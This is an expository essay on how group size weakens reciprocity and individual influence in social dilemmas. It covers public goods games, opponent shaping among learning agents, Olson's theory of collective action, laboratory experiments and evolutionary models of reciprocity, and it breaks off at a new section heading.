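# Group size and the weakening of reciprocity and individual influence in social dilemmas

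## Social dilemmas, reciprocity and learning agents

In a social dilemma, each member of a group gains by defecting, yet all are better off if all cooperate. *Social Dilemmas* (Dawes, 1980), a review of the psychological research, gives the example of home heating during a fuel shortage. A household that turns down its thermostat is cold and saves a negligible amount of fuel, but if every household keeps its thermostat high, the fuel may run out and all of them freeze. Pollution, overfishing and wage inflation have a similar structure.

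One way out of a social dilemma is reciprocity, which means cooperating with those who cooperate and stopping when they stop. This often works between two parties. In 1740 the philosopher David Hume, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, observed that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share because each sees that the project will fail if he doesn't do his part. Hume thought a thousand people could never manage it, since each would look for a pretext to leave the work to the rest. The economist Mancur Olson developed this contrast into a general theory in 1965. Several things change at once between two neighbours and a thousand people, so it is harder to tell exactly what weakens.

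### The prisoner's dilemma

The smallest social dilemma has two players, who choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each player receives T (the temptation) for defecting alone, R (the reward) for mutual cooperation, P (the punishment) for mutual defection, or S (the sucker's payoff) for cooperating alone. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* sets out.

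In one example, the payoffs are T = 0, R = −1, P = −2 and S = −3, where each −1 can represent a year in prison. If the other player cooperates, defecting yields 0 and cooperating yields −1. If the other player defects, defecting yields −2 and cooperating yields −3. Either way, a player gains 1 by defecting and lowers the other player's payoff by 2. If both defect for this reason, each gets −2, but each would have got −1 if both had cooperated.

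### The linear public goods game

The standard model for larger groups is the linear public goods game. Each of n players may contribute an amount c to a pool. An experimenter multiplies the pool by r and divides it equally among all n players, whether or not they contributed. Each unit contributed therefore returns r/n to every player, including the contributor. Economists call r/n the marginal per capita return.

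Suppose that j of a player's co-players cooperate. The player then earns

- rc(j + 1)/n − c by cooperating,
- rcj/n by defecting.

The difference is c(1 − r/n), the net cost of cooperating, which is what a contributor puts in minus what they get back from it. It does not depend on j, so the advantage of defecting is the same however many others cooperate. *Awareness in collective decision-making* (2026) explains why r has to lie between 1 and n. If r is below 1, contributions create no value for the group. If r is above n, a contributor gets back more than they put in, and the dilemma disappears.

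With four players, a multiplier of 2 and a contribution of 1, the payoffs are these:

| Cooperating co-players (j) | Payoff for cooperating | Payoff for defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.5 |

Each contribution of 1 becomes 2, which the four players split equally, so the contributor gets back only half a unit. A defector therefore earns half a unit more than a cooperator in every row, even though four cooperators earn 1 each and four defectors earn nothing.

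The prisoner's dilemma above is also a public goods game, with n = 2, c = 3 and r = 4/3, once one subtracts 2 from every payoff. Conversely, *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games* (2024) notes that a linear public goods game among n players is equivalent to each of them playing a two-player game with each of the n − 1 others. In the four-player case, each of these small games has a cost of 1/6 for cooperating and a benefit of 1/2 for the partner. But a player has to make the same move in all the small games, so nobody can contribute towards one co-player and withhold from another. Much of the trouble with large groups comes from this constraint.

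### Repetition and tit-for-tat

In a single round, neither game gives a self-interested player any reason to cooperate. Repeating the game can create one, because players can then use conditional strategies, which base a player's next move on others' earlier moves. The best known is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move.

Tit-for-tat gives the other player enough reason to cooperate only if future payoffs count enough. The discount factor, δ, is the weight of next round's payoff relative to this round's. With δ = 0.9, a payoff of 10 in the next round is worth 9 now. One can also read δ as the probability of another round.

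A player in the prisoner's dilemma above who defects once against tit-for-tat gains 1 now but loses 2 in the next round, when the tit-for-tat player defects in return. Defecting once is therefore worse than cooperating throughout if 2δ > 1, that is, if δ is above one half. Defecting in every round yields 0 once and −2 in each later round, compared with −1 in every round for cooperating, so it is also worse if δ is above one half. In general, cooperating with a tit-for-tat player is the better choice in a two-player game of this kind if δ times the benefit that one player's cooperation brings the other exceeds the net loss from cooperating.

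This makes cooperation possible but not certain. Two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, since neither can gain by cooperating alone, and the payoffs do not determine which pattern a pair will follow.

### Naive learners and shapers

Learning agents find their strategies by trial and adjustment. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the strategy of an agent that remembers one round consists of five numbers, which are its probabilities of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. A naive learner treats the other player as a fixed part of the environment. It repeatedly estimates how a small change in each probability would affect its own expected reward, then adjusts the probabilities slightly in the direction that increases that reward.

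Whether the learner drifts towards cooperation or defection depends on the other player's responsiveness, β. In a pair, β is the other player's probability of cooperating after the learner has cooperated, minus that probability after the learner has defected. It is 0 for a player who ignores the learner and 1 for tit-for-tat. With the payoffs above, and with the learner's later moves held fixed, one extra act of cooperation lowers the learner's payoff by 1 now and adds an expected 2δβ in the next round. At δ = 0.96 the net effect is −1 + 1.92β, so the same learning rule moves the learner towards defection when β is below about 0.52 and towards cooperation when β is above it.

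A player who understands this can pick β for what it does to the learner. That is opponent shaping: choosing one's behaviour for its effect on how other agents learn. An agent that does so is a shaper. ("Opponent" is a term of art here and covers co-players whose interests partly coincide with the shaper's.)

This form of the idea goes back to *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017), usually shortened to LOLA. A naive learner adjusts its strategy parameters θ₁ to increase its expected reward V₁(θ₁, θ₂), treating the other's parameters θ₂ as fixed. A LOLA agent adjusts θ₁ to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ is the step that a naive co-player is about to take, and accounts for how that step depends on θ₁. This adds a term to its update that multiplies how much the agent would gain if the co-player changed (∂V₁/∂θ₂) by how much the agent's own strategy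 alters the direction in which the co-player learns (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂). Over 50 training runs with the payoffs used above, pairs of naive learners ended near mutual defection, averaging −1.98 a round, while pairs of LOLA agents mostly learned tit-for-tat and averaged −1.06.

Shaping can benefit both agents while benefiting the shaper more. When Foerster and colleagues paired a LOLA agent with a naive learner, the LOLA agent earned −1.28 and the learner −1.54. Both did better than two naive learners paired together.

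*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) lists three weaknesses of LOLA: it assumes knowledge of the co-player's learning rule, it depends on derivatives that are noisy to estimate, and it looks only one learning step ahead. Some later methods let the shaper learn from experience how its behavior changes a co-player over many updates. Others, such as Advantage Alignment, described in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026), apply to more than two agents. Foerster and colleagues remarked that their derivation holds for any number of agents. The algebra does hold, but it does not establish how large the second factor remains when the co-player has many other agents to learn from.

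### Leverage and the size of the group

That second factor measures leverage, which is how far a change in one player's conditional behaviour changes a co-player's incentives or conduct. In the two-player example, when one player moves from β = 0 to β = 1, the co-player's incentive to cooperate shifts by 1.92, nearly twice what is needed to offset the net cost of 1.

In a pair, all the harm of a defection falls on one person, who knows for certain who caused it and can respond in the next round. Dawes thought this made pairs so unusual that he left two-person experiments out of his review, although they were the great majority. With three or four players, he wrote, people may still try to shape a particular person's behaviour, but the effect is diluted.

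The four-player game illustrates the dilution. Suppose one player withholds a contribution after any defection, and the other players' moves do not depend on the past. A co-player who defects saves 0.5 now and loses 0.5 in the next round, which at δ = 0.96 is worth 0.48, slightly less than the gain. If the reciprocator instead follows the average conduct of the three co-players, a single defection lowers its probability of cooperating by only a third, and the expected loss shrinks to 0.16. In both cases the other two players lose as much from the reciprocator's response as the defector does. If all three of the defector's co-players withheld their contributions in reply, the defector would lose 1.44 and have ample reason to cooperate. Reciprocity by a whole group can therefore remain strong even when reciprocity by one member, which is what leverage concerns, has become weak.

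The comparison with the pair is not quite fair because the per-head return also differs, falling from 2/3 in the two-player game to 1/2 in the four-player game. Shank, Kashima and colleagues point out in *Dilemma of Dilemmas* that when a group grows, one can hold fixed either the multiplier r or the per-head return r/n, but not both.

If r stays at 2 while the group grows from 4 to 100, full cooperation still yields 1 each, but the per-head return falls from 0.5 to 0.02 and the net cost of cooperating rises from 0.5 to 0.98. Withholding a contribution now deprives each co-player of only 0.02, so the payoffs alone reduce a lone reciprocator's leverage. A cash prize that a team divides among its members works roughly like this. If r/n stays at 0.5 instead, r must rise to 50, and full cooperation yields 49 each. The net cost remains 0.5, and a withheld contribution hurts each co-player as much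 as it did in the smaller group. A street lamp is similar, since it lights the road equally well for ten residents or a hundred. If leverage declines when r/n is constant, the cause must be something other than shrinking shares.

The choice also affects how people behave. Shank and colleagues had 390 participants play 31 rounds in groups of two or five. With the multiplier fixed, the larger groups cooperated less. With the per-head return fixed, they cooperated more than pairs when that return was low (0.6) and about as much when it was high (0.8). *Group size effect on cooperation in social dilemmas* (2014) reports a similar split in one-shot games: cooperation rose with group size when the benefit of full cooperation grew in proportion to n, and fell when that benefit stayed constant. Players cannot reciprocate in a single round, so these results reflect willingness to contribute rather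 than leverage.

The computer experiments in *Leading the Pack* (Souly, Willi and colleagues, 2023) include a many-player prisoner's dilemma in which a player always gains 1 by defecting and 2 from each co-player who cooperates. This amounts to a fixed per-head return of 2/3. Across the several games in the study, the advantage of shapers over naive learners still shrank as groups grew from three to five.

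"Group size" thus covers several changes that usually occur together. As a group grows, each contribution may become a smaller share of what a co-player receives. A player who responds to the group's average responds less to any one member. Players also find it harder to tell who did what. Coordination becomes harder because a would-be cooperator has to count on more people to cooperate.

Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, tried to isolate the last of these. They ran repeated dilemmas in groups of two, three, four, six and nine. They kept the payoffs for full cooperation, full defection, lone cooperation and lone defection the same at every size, so the smallest discount factor at which cooperation can be an equilibrium was also the same. Cooperation still fell as groups grew, and they attribute the fall to strategic uncertainty, the risk of settling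 on a cooperative strategy without knowing whether the others will. But their design does not rule out weaker leverage as a contributing cause, because payoffs depend on the fraction of co-players who cooperate. In a group of nine, one co-player's switch to defection reduces a cooperator's payoff by only an eighth as much as it does in a pair.

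## How one contribution loses weight in a larger group

Olson (1965) pointed out in *The Logic of Collective Action* that people with a common interest will not necessarily act on it together. Many social scientists had assumed they would. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the usual view of pressure groups was that one could predict what the government would do by counting the people who wanted a policy and weighting them by how strongly they wanted it. But every wheat farmer may want a government-supported price and still prefer that other farmers pay for the lobbying, since each gets the higher price either way.

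Olson made two claims about group size that are easy to confuse. The first is that the larger a group is, the further it falls short of the amount of a shared good that would be best for it. The second is that in a large enough group, no member notices whether any other has contributed, so nobody has a reason to respond. Critics have mostly disputed the first claim, but the second matters more for leverage.

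### The member's share

If a good is worth V to a group and costs C to provide, a member who receives a fraction F of the group's gain will buy it alone if F × V is greater than C. Olson's example is a group of property owners lobbying for a tax rebate. If the campaign costs $10,000 and saves the owners $100,000 in total, five equal owners save $20,000 each, so any one of them could pay for the whole campaign and come out ahead. A hundred equal owners save only $1,000 each, so none of them would pay for it alone. But if one of the hundred owns 15% of the property, that owner saves $15,000 and has reason to pay while the other 99 free-ride, which Olson called the "exploitation" of the great by the small.

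Even when somebody pays, the group usually gets too little. The group would do best to keep spending until another dollar brings its members only a dollar of benefit in total. A member acting alone counts only their own share of that benefit, a fraction F, and so stops once another dollar brings the group less than 1/F dollars. This threshold is $5 in a group of five equal members and $100 in a group of a hundred. Olson added that larger groups also cost more to organise.

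His empirical evidence was weak. He cited, for instance, a study of a bank in which the committees that took action averaged 6.5 members and the others 14. But the bank's secretary explained that it kept committees small when it wanted action and made them larger when it wanted a range of opinions, so the difference is poor evidence of how size affects a committee.

### Whether anybody notices

For large groups, Olson also rejected an objection that amounts to an argument from reciprocity, which is that a rational member might keep paying dues because, if he stopped, others would stop too and the organisation would fail. Olson argued that when one of several thousand members stops paying, nobody else's burden rises noticeably, so nobody changes plans because of it, and the member can foresee this. He compared the member to a firm in a competitive market, which does not hold back its output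 for fear that rivals will expand theirs, because its own output is too small to affect the price.

Olson distinguished three kinds of group. In a *privileged* group, at least one member gains enough from the good to provide it alone. In an *intermediate* group, no member does, but the group is small enough that members notice when one of them stops contributing. The others may then stop too, and a member who expects this may keep contributing, but Olson considered the outcome indeterminate. In a *latent* group, one member's contribution makes no noticeable difference to anyone else, and Olson expected such a group to obtain nothing without *selective incentives*, which are rewards or penalties that depend on whether the individual contributes.

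His main example is taxation. He observed that no major state in modern history has managed to support itself through voluntary contributions, despite the pull of patriotism. A tax penalty falls only on the person who failed to pay, whereas withdrawing one's own contribution is much less targeted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that members who already provide a good for themselves cannot punish free riders by stopping without losing the good too.

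Olson's argument depends on the word "noticeable", which he used inconsistently. He mostly meant a perceptible effect on another member's costs or benefits, but in a footnote he allowed that a group could make contributions noticeable by publicising them, which changes what members know. A published list of donors can reveal that one person in a thousand has stopped giving without making the other 999 any worse off. The argument also risks being circular, because he defined a latent group as one whose members have nothing to react to. Olson saw a similar risk in his claim about supply and answered it with the empirical hypothesis that the goods large groups want generally cost more than any one member's share of the benefit. He offered no comparable estimate of how large a group has to be before its members stop reacting to one another.

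### Both claims in the public goods game

In the linear public goods game, Olson's point about the member's share corresponds to the net cost of contributing, c(1 − r/n). His point about noticing corresponds to the amount each co-player loses when somebody withholds a contribution, rc/n. The table shows both quantities as the group grows, first with the multiplier r fixed and then with the per-head return r/n fixed.

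| Players (n) | Net cost, r = 3 | Loss to each co-player, r = 3 | Net cost, r/n = 0.5 | Loss to each co-player, r/n = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25c | 0.75c | 0.5c | 0.5c |
| 10 | 0.70c | 0.30c | 0.5c | 0.5c |
| 40 | 0.925c | 0.075c | 0.5c | 0.5c |
| 100 | 0.97c | 0.03c | 0.5c | 0.5c |

With r fixed at 3, the payoffs support both of Olson's claims. A group of two would be privileged, because a member who contributed c would get back 1.5c.

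With the per-head return fixed at 0.5, neither claim has such a basis, but one defection does take away a smaller share of what a co-player receives as the group grows. If all four members of a small group contribute, each gets 2c from the pool, and one defection removes a quarter of it. In a group of 100, each gets 50c, and one defection removes a hundredth. Whether people respond to the absolute loss or to the proportion is a psychological question that can't be settled from the payoffs alone.

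The table also shows why the standard theory predicts no size effect in this game. A net cost of 0.25c is already enough to stop a self-interested player from contributing in a single round, so raising it to 0.97c does not change the prediction. Repeating the game a known number of times does not change it either. Nobody has a reason to contribute in the last round, so contributing in the round before cannot earn cooperation in the last, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. If group size affects contributions in such games, it must work through motives other than the player's own money, or through beliefs about how others will behave.

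### Goods that cost no more to share

Olson's claim about supply can also fail outside this game. He emphasised that a member's fraction F of the benefit falls as the group grows, but the decision to provide the good depends on F × V, and the total benefit V often grows too. If each new property owner adds a house and its tax saving, an owner who was going to save $15,000 still does, because the smaller fraction applies to a larger total. That owner's reason to pay weakens only if the campaign becomes more expensive.

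The sociologists Oliver and Marwell developed this objection in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action* (1988). They accepted Olson's argument for goods whose cost rises in proportion to the number of people who share them, but the cost of many public goods doesn't rise this way. A bridge costs the same however many people cross it, and lobbying for a tax loophole may cost the same whether one company benefits or a thousand. In such cases, a larger group is more likely to include someone willing and able to pay.

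One example is a computer centre that needs a single user to pay for a connection to an international network. If one user in a hundred is willing and able to pay, the probability that a centre with n users has at least one such person is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. This is about 10% for ten users, a little over 60% for a hundred, and almost 100% for a thousand.

A larger group may even need fewer contributors. In another example, users want to buy a $125 program and would give $5 each on average. If everyone would give exactly $5, 25 of them must contribute. If a few would give much more, the 15 most generous can cover the cost in a group of 100, and the seven most generous can in a group of 10,000. Oliver and Marwell thought this fitted the evidence on protest better than Olson's theory did. Earlier researchers had found that the size of the Black population best predicted where riots occurred in American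 cities in the 1960s, and that student numbers predicted campus demonstrations.

A weakness of their calculations is that they treat each person's willingness to pay as fixed. A user who would pay for the connection may hold off in the hope that somebody else will, and that hope becomes more reasonable as the number of users grows. The probability that someone pays may therefore be somewhat lower than the formula's result, which is the probability that at least one user is willing to pay.

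The objection does not give the ordinary member any more weight, either. Oliver and Marwell agreed with Olson that collective action almost never consists of small, unnoticeable gifts from thousands of isolated people. They attributed it to a few large contributors who know one another and can make a visible difference. Olson had conceded in a footnote that a large group might obtain a small amount of a good whose cost stayed constant, but he called this case empirically trivial. Oliver and Marwell considered the case normal, at least for political causes.

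### Prizes that members divide

In *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox* (2001), the economists Esteban and Ray showed that Olson's argument can fail even for goods that members have to divide. The compromise position had been that he was right about those goods and wrong only about goods that everyone can enjoy in full. In Esteban and Ray's model, several groups compete for a prize, and a group's probability of winning equals its share of the total effort. The prize can be public within the group, like a law its members want, private, like a sum of money they split, or a mixture of the two.

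Whether a larger group exerts more total effort depends on how quickly effort becomes more costly. Suppose a group competing for a cash prize doubles in size, which halves each member's stake, while rival groups' effort and the odds of winning stay constant. Each member then cuts back until the last unit of effort costs half as much as before. If the cost of effort is proportional to its square, each member halves their effort and the group's total stays the same. If the cost is proportional to the cube, each member cuts back by only about 29%, and the total rises by about 41%. If the cost is nearly linear, members cut back so sharply that the total falls.

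Under Esteban and Ray's general condition, a larger group is more likely to win if s is at least 1 − e. Here e is the percentage by which the cost of one more unit of effort rises when effort rises by 1%, and s is the share of a member's potential gain that comes from the public part of the prize. Even a purely private prize meets the condition when e is above 1, but when e is 0.5, at least half of the member's gain has to be public. As a group grows, each member's share of the private part shrinks, so s rises. Any prize with some public content therefore meets the condition once the group is large enough, as long as e is above zero.

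They argued that rising costs are the usual case when people give their time, because there are only 24 hours in a day. Money is different for groups that can borrow easily. In the linear public goods game, the last unit contributed costs as much as the first, so the argument about rising costs does not apply.

With a purely private prize, members of larger groups are worse off on average, even when their group is more likely to win. Each member also puts in less effort in a larger group, whatever the type of prize. Olson's claim about the group's total therefore fails in many cases where his reasoning about the individual still holds.

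Oliver and Marwell later called it well established that Olson's claim about supply was either tautological or wrong. His broader point has held up better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits him with exposing a fallacy of composition, the assumption that what is in a group's interest must be in each member's interest.

### Experiments with a fixed per-head return

Laboratory experiments can enlarge a group while either letting the per-head return fall or holding it constant. *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision* (Isaac and Walker, 1988), an early study of groups of four and ten, found that larger groups gave less when the return fell with size, but found no reliable difference when it stayed constant.

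In *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994) extended the comparison beyond ten people to groups of 40 and 100. They ran 87 experiments with 1,908 participants. In most of the experiments, each person received 50 tokens in each of ten rounds and divided them between a private account and a group account. After each round, participants saw the total in the group account but not who had contributed.

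At a per-head return of 0.30, groups of 40 and 100 gave more than groups of four and ten. At 0.75, size made no discernible difference. Large groups showed the steep decline that Olson's argument suggests only when the researchers lowered the return to 0.03, in groups of 40. One of these groups, playing for cash in a single session, was giving nothing by the tenth round.

To get around the limits of their laboratories, Isaac and colleagues ran most of the experiments over several days, letting participants log in remotely, rewarding them with extra course credit, and counting anyone who failed to log in as contributing nothing. At the 0.30 return, the share of missed decisions in the later rounds reached about 60% in groups of four, compared with 35–45% in groups of 100. Some of the apparent advantage of large groups may therefore reflect attendance, although people may also have been more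 willing to log in when they had more to gain. Three cash experiments with groups of 40, each completed in one sitting, reduce this concern because contributions were even higher than in the course-credit version.

In *Public good provision by large groups*, Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues (2019) linked four German laboratories so that up to 100 people could play at the same time for cash. The returns were low enough to test Olson's argument properly, at 0.02 and 0.04 in groups of 60 and 100, compared with 0.25 in groups of eight. The experiment involved 2,840 people, with at least eight groups in each condition.

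In the groups of eight playing across linked laboratories, contributions fell from 41.8% of the endowment in the first round to 12.6% in the tenth. Weimann and colleagues report that the large groups provided the public good much as the small ones did, even though each member received only two or four cents for every euro contributed. At the same return, groups of 100 gave more than groups of 60. Cutting the return from four cents to two reduced contributions sharply. Weimann and colleagues also cite an internet experiment by Diederich and colleagues (2016) in which larger groups gave more, though at a much higher return.

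### Why the direction changes

Whether larger groups cooperate more or less depends on the payoff rule, even in one-shot games. Barcelo and Capraro (2015), in *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas*, recruited participants online for two games. In the first, each player had 10 cents to keep or contribute, and each cent contributed paid half a cent to every player in the group. The average contribution was 3.9 cents in groups of four and 6.9 cents in groups of 40. In the second, a player could give up 10 cents to create 30 cents for the other players to share. In pairs, 41% did so, compared with 26% in groups of eleven.

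Part of the explanation is how much good a contribution does for its cost. Suppose a player values a cent for any co-player at a fraction w of a cent for themselves. Contributing has a net cost of c(n − r)/n and gives the n − 1 co-players rc/n each. It is worthwhile if w is greater than

(n − r) / (r(n − 1)).

Isaac and colleagues arrived at the same expression from a different direction. In their version, it is how much the others must give on average, per token the player gives, for the player to do no worse than if everyone gave nothing. A low value thus makes contributing more attractive both to someone who cares about the group and to someone who hopes the group will follow. These are the values for the per-head returns in their experiments:

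| Per-head return | n = 4 | n = 10 | n = 40 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.009 | 0.003 |
| 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 0.03 | – | – | 0.83 | 0.33 |

(The dashes mark group sizes at which a return of 0.03 would make contributions wasteful for the group.) At a return of 0.30, the hurdle drops from 0.78 to almost nothing as the group grows, and contributions rose. At 0.75, the hurdle is already low, so a larger group changes little. At 0.03 in a group of 40, the hurdle is about as high as for four people at 0.30, and contributions were similarly low.

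With the multiplier fixed at 3, the hurdle rises instead, from 0.11 at n = 4 to 0.26 at n = 10 and 0.33 at n = 100. Consistent with this, Isaac and colleagues found lower contributions in groups of ten with a marginal per capita return of 0.30 than in groups of four with a return of 0.75. But the hurdle never exceeds 1/r, so most of the increase occurs while the group is still fairly small.

Weimann and colleagues preferred a different measure, the gap between the per-head return and 1/n, the lowest return at which contributing benefits the group. They argued that a wider gap makes the advantages of cooperation more obvious, and a second series of experiments supported this. The measure works less well for comparing small groups with large ones. The gap is 0.125 for their groups of eight and at most 0.03 for their large groups, yet they found that both provided the good in much the same way.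 The hurdle in the formula is 0.43 for the groups of eight and between 0.24 and 0.83 for the large groups, which seems to fit that finding better.

Neither account explains why cooperation was lower in the larger group in Barcelo and Capraro's second game. Contributing cost 10 cents and produced a total benefit of 30 cents in both group sizes, so the cost stayed at one third of the benefit. The main change was that each co-player received 3 cents from a contribution instead of 30. The evidence for the drop in cooperation is modest, with about 75 people in each condition and a p-value of 0.04. Barcelo and Capraro suggest that a dislike of unequal outcomes discourages cooperation in the larger group. People may also see less point in a gift that hardly affects any one recipient, an idea close to Olson's noticeable contribution. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

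The effect of group size appears to be small across public goods experiments generally. Barcelo and Capraro cite Zelmer's meta-analysis of 27 such experiments, which found a moderate positive effect, significant only at the 10% level.

Isaac and colleagues found signs that people try to provoke a reaction from others, though none of this directly tests whether members of a large group react to one another. Some participants gave a lot in one round and little in the next, which the researchers interpreted as a possible attempt to signal. In groups of ten at a return of 0.30, contributions also fell more slowly when the game was longer. They fell from 57.5% to 6.8% over 40 rounds in two experiments, and were still at 19.2% after 60 rounds in a third. People hoping to influence others have more reason to keep contributing when more rounds remain, whereas people merely learning that defection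 earns them more should stop at about the same round however long the game is. However, there were only three of these long experiments, and the participants had taken part in earlier ones. Isaac and colleagues also did not establish whether the signals changed what anyone else did.

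## Why reciprocity struggles to spread in larger groups

Olson thought that members of a large group would have nothing to respond to, but reciprocity struggles to spread even when members can see how many others contribute. In *The Evolution of Reciprocity in Sizable Groups* (1988), Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson compared people who contribute only while enough others do with people who never contribute. In their model, whichever strategy earns more becomes more common. Earlier models had shown reciprocity spreading fairly easily among pairs, but Boyd and Richerson found that the conditions for it become very restrictive as groups grow. N. V. Joshi had modelled the same kind of strategy a year earlier, in *Evolution of Cooperation by Reciprocation within Structured Demes*, and found a similar result.

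### How the model works

In the model, each member of a large population follows one of two strategies. Groups of n people form at random and play a linear public goods game. After each round, another follows with probability w, so a group plays an average of w/(1 − w) rounds after the first, or nine when w = 0.9. When the games end, the strategy with the higher average payoff becomes more common, and new groups form.

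Unconditional defectors never contribute. Reciprocators contribute in the first round, and afterwards only if at least k of their n − 1 co-players contributed in the previous round. In a pair, with k = 1, this threshold strategy is tit-for-tat.

If a contribution costs 1, a reciprocator loses a net 1 − r/n by contributing in the first round, and so starts out that far behind a defector in the same position. Only later cooperation can make up the loss, and whether any follows depends on who else is in the group.

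In this population, it is one question whether reciprocators can resist defectors once nearly everyone reciprocates, and another whether a few reciprocators can spread when nearly everyone defects. If cooperation had to start among defectors, answering the first question doesn't explain how it started.

### When reciprocators demand full cooperation

The strictest reciprocators contribute only if all n − 1 co-players did (k = n − 1). If the group contains even one defector, every reciprocator stops after the first round and nobody earns anything more. If everyone is a reciprocator, each member earns r − 1 in every round.

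Let p be the share of reciprocators in the population. The probability that all of a player's co-players are reciprocators is then pⁿ⁻¹. Being a reciprocator costs 1 − r/n in the first round, and with probability pⁿ⁻¹ it brings r − 1 in each of the w/(1 − w) further rounds. Reciprocity therefore pays at least as well as defection if

pⁿ⁻¹ · (r − 1) · w/(1 − w) ≥ 1 − r/n.

The table gives the share of reciprocators this requires when w = 0.9.

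| Players (n) | Required share, r = 3 | Required share, r/n = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| 50 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

Once strict reciprocators, who cooperate only if everyone else did in the previous round, are common, they can easily resist defectors. A lone defector gains a little in the first round and then loses the benefit of everyone's cooperation. If each cooperator gives up 1 unit of payoff to produce 3 units shared equally by the group, reciprocators resist defectors when the probability of another round is above about 0.11 in a group of four and 0.26 in a group of ten. This threshold never exceeds one third, however large the group is.

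When reciprocators are rare, they are unlikely to find themselves in a group made up entirely of reciprocators, especially if the group is large. If a tenth of the population reciprocates and groups form at random, a reciprocator in a group of four has a one in a thousand chance that the other three members also reciprocate. In a group of ten, the chance that the other nine do is one in a billion.

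Longer games don't help much in larger groups. Suppose half the population reciprocates and contributions are multiplied by r = 3. In a group of four, reciprocity breaks even if the game lasts an average of one round after the first. That number rises to about 180 in a group of ten and about 260 trillion in a group of 50.

The last column of the table shows that the required share still rises towards 1 as the group grows when the per-head return is fixed at 0.5, so shrinking shares are not the main problem. The gain from full cooperation rises roughly in proportion to n, but the probability of achieving it falls exponentially.

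The same probability limits one reciprocator's influence. After the first round, a player's reciprocity makes a difference only if all the others reciprocate too. That requires one other reciprocator in a pair and 49 in a group of 50.

In *Why People Punish Defectors*, Henrich and Boyd (2001) took the 1988 result to mean that selection is unlikely to favour cooperation in groups larger than about ten unless relatedness is very high. They thought that reciprocity and kinship alone could hardly ever produce or maintain cooperation in groups of 100 or 1,000. Ten is a rule of thumb because the formula has no threshold at that size, and the required share also depends on the multiplier and the length of the game.

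### Strict and tolerant reciprocators

Strict reciprocity also makes no allowance for mistakes, so the first one ends cooperation for good. If each player fails to contribute by mistake in 1% of rounds, someone slips about once every 25 rounds in a group of four and once every two or three rounds in a group of 50.

An obvious remedy is to demand less. A reciprocator in a group of ten might keep contributing as long as seven of the nine others do. What a player gains by being this kind of reciprocator, compared with defecting, depends on how many co-players are reciprocators:

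- With fewer than k, cooperation ends after the first round whatever the player does, and a reciprocator has wasted 1 − r/n.
- With exactly k, the player is pivotal. The group goes on cooperating if the player is a reciprocator and stops if the player is a defector.
- With more than k, the group goes on cooperating in either case, so a reciprocator gives up 1 − r/n in every round for nothing.

Strict reciprocators never face the last situation, because their k equals the number of other group members. Tolerant reciprocators face it more often as they become more common. The table shows the result for groups of ten with r = 3 and w = 0.9.

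| Cooperating co-players required (k) | Share at which reciprocators gain ground |
|---|---|
| 9 | above 0.70 |
| 8 | 0.58 to 0.95 |
| 7 | 0.49 to 0.81 |
| 6 | 0.42 to 0.64 |
| 5 or fewer | never |

Relaxing the requirement from nine to seven lets reciprocators start to spread once they make up 49% of the population, rather than 70%. Above about 81%, however, defectors earn more than reciprocators, because most groups then contain enough reciprocators to sustain cooperation despite a free rider. The population therefore settles into a mixture of the two strategies.

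At thresholds below six, the two ranges of failure meet, because groups with just enough reciprocators produce too little to make up for the groups with too few or too many. Some low thresholds can work in much longer games, where a rare group with just enough reciprocators earns enough to offset many failures. In this example, no threshold lets reciprocators spread from a small share, and only the strictest lets them take over completely.

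### What relatedness changes

The argument so far applies to groups that form at random. If relatives tend to live together, a rare reciprocator has a better chance of meeting other reciprocators, because relatives may have inherited the same strategy. In a simple model of this, each co-player has a certain probability of sharing the player's strategy through common descent, and is otherwise a random draw from the population. The probability is a half for full siblings and an eighth for first cousins.

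Relatedness can favour cooperation even in a single round, because the benefits of contributing then fall partly on people with the same strategy. The table therefore compares the relatedness that cooperators need in a single round with the relatedness that strict reciprocators need in a repeated game. Both values are for a rare strategy, with r = 1.5 (a multiplier of 3 would leave no dilemma in a pair) and w = 0.9.

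| Players (n) | Relatedness needed, single round | Relatedness needed, repeated game |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| 50 | 0.66 | 0.66 |

Repetition makes reciprocity much easier to start in a pair. People less closely related than first cousins can start it, whereas in a single round even half-siblings (relatedness 0.25) could not. In a group of ten, repetition barely lowers the relatedness required, and reciprocators still need to be more closely related than full siblings. With 50 players, repetition no longer matters, because the chance that all 49 co-players are reciprocators is so small that any cooperation that evolves depends on kinship alone.

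Tolerating some defectors helps here as well. In groups of ten half-siblings, a rare reciprocator has about a four-in-a-million chance that all nine others are reciprocators, but a 5% chance that at least five are. Reciprocators who need only five others would form cooperative groups far more often, but, as usual, they would also support more free riders once they were common.

The calculation assumes that each co-player's strategy is drawn independently, which probably understates the role of kinship. If a group consists of one or two families, its members' strategies are correlated, and groups made up entirely of reciprocators are more common than one would expect from the average relatedness.

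### Contributions that vary continuously

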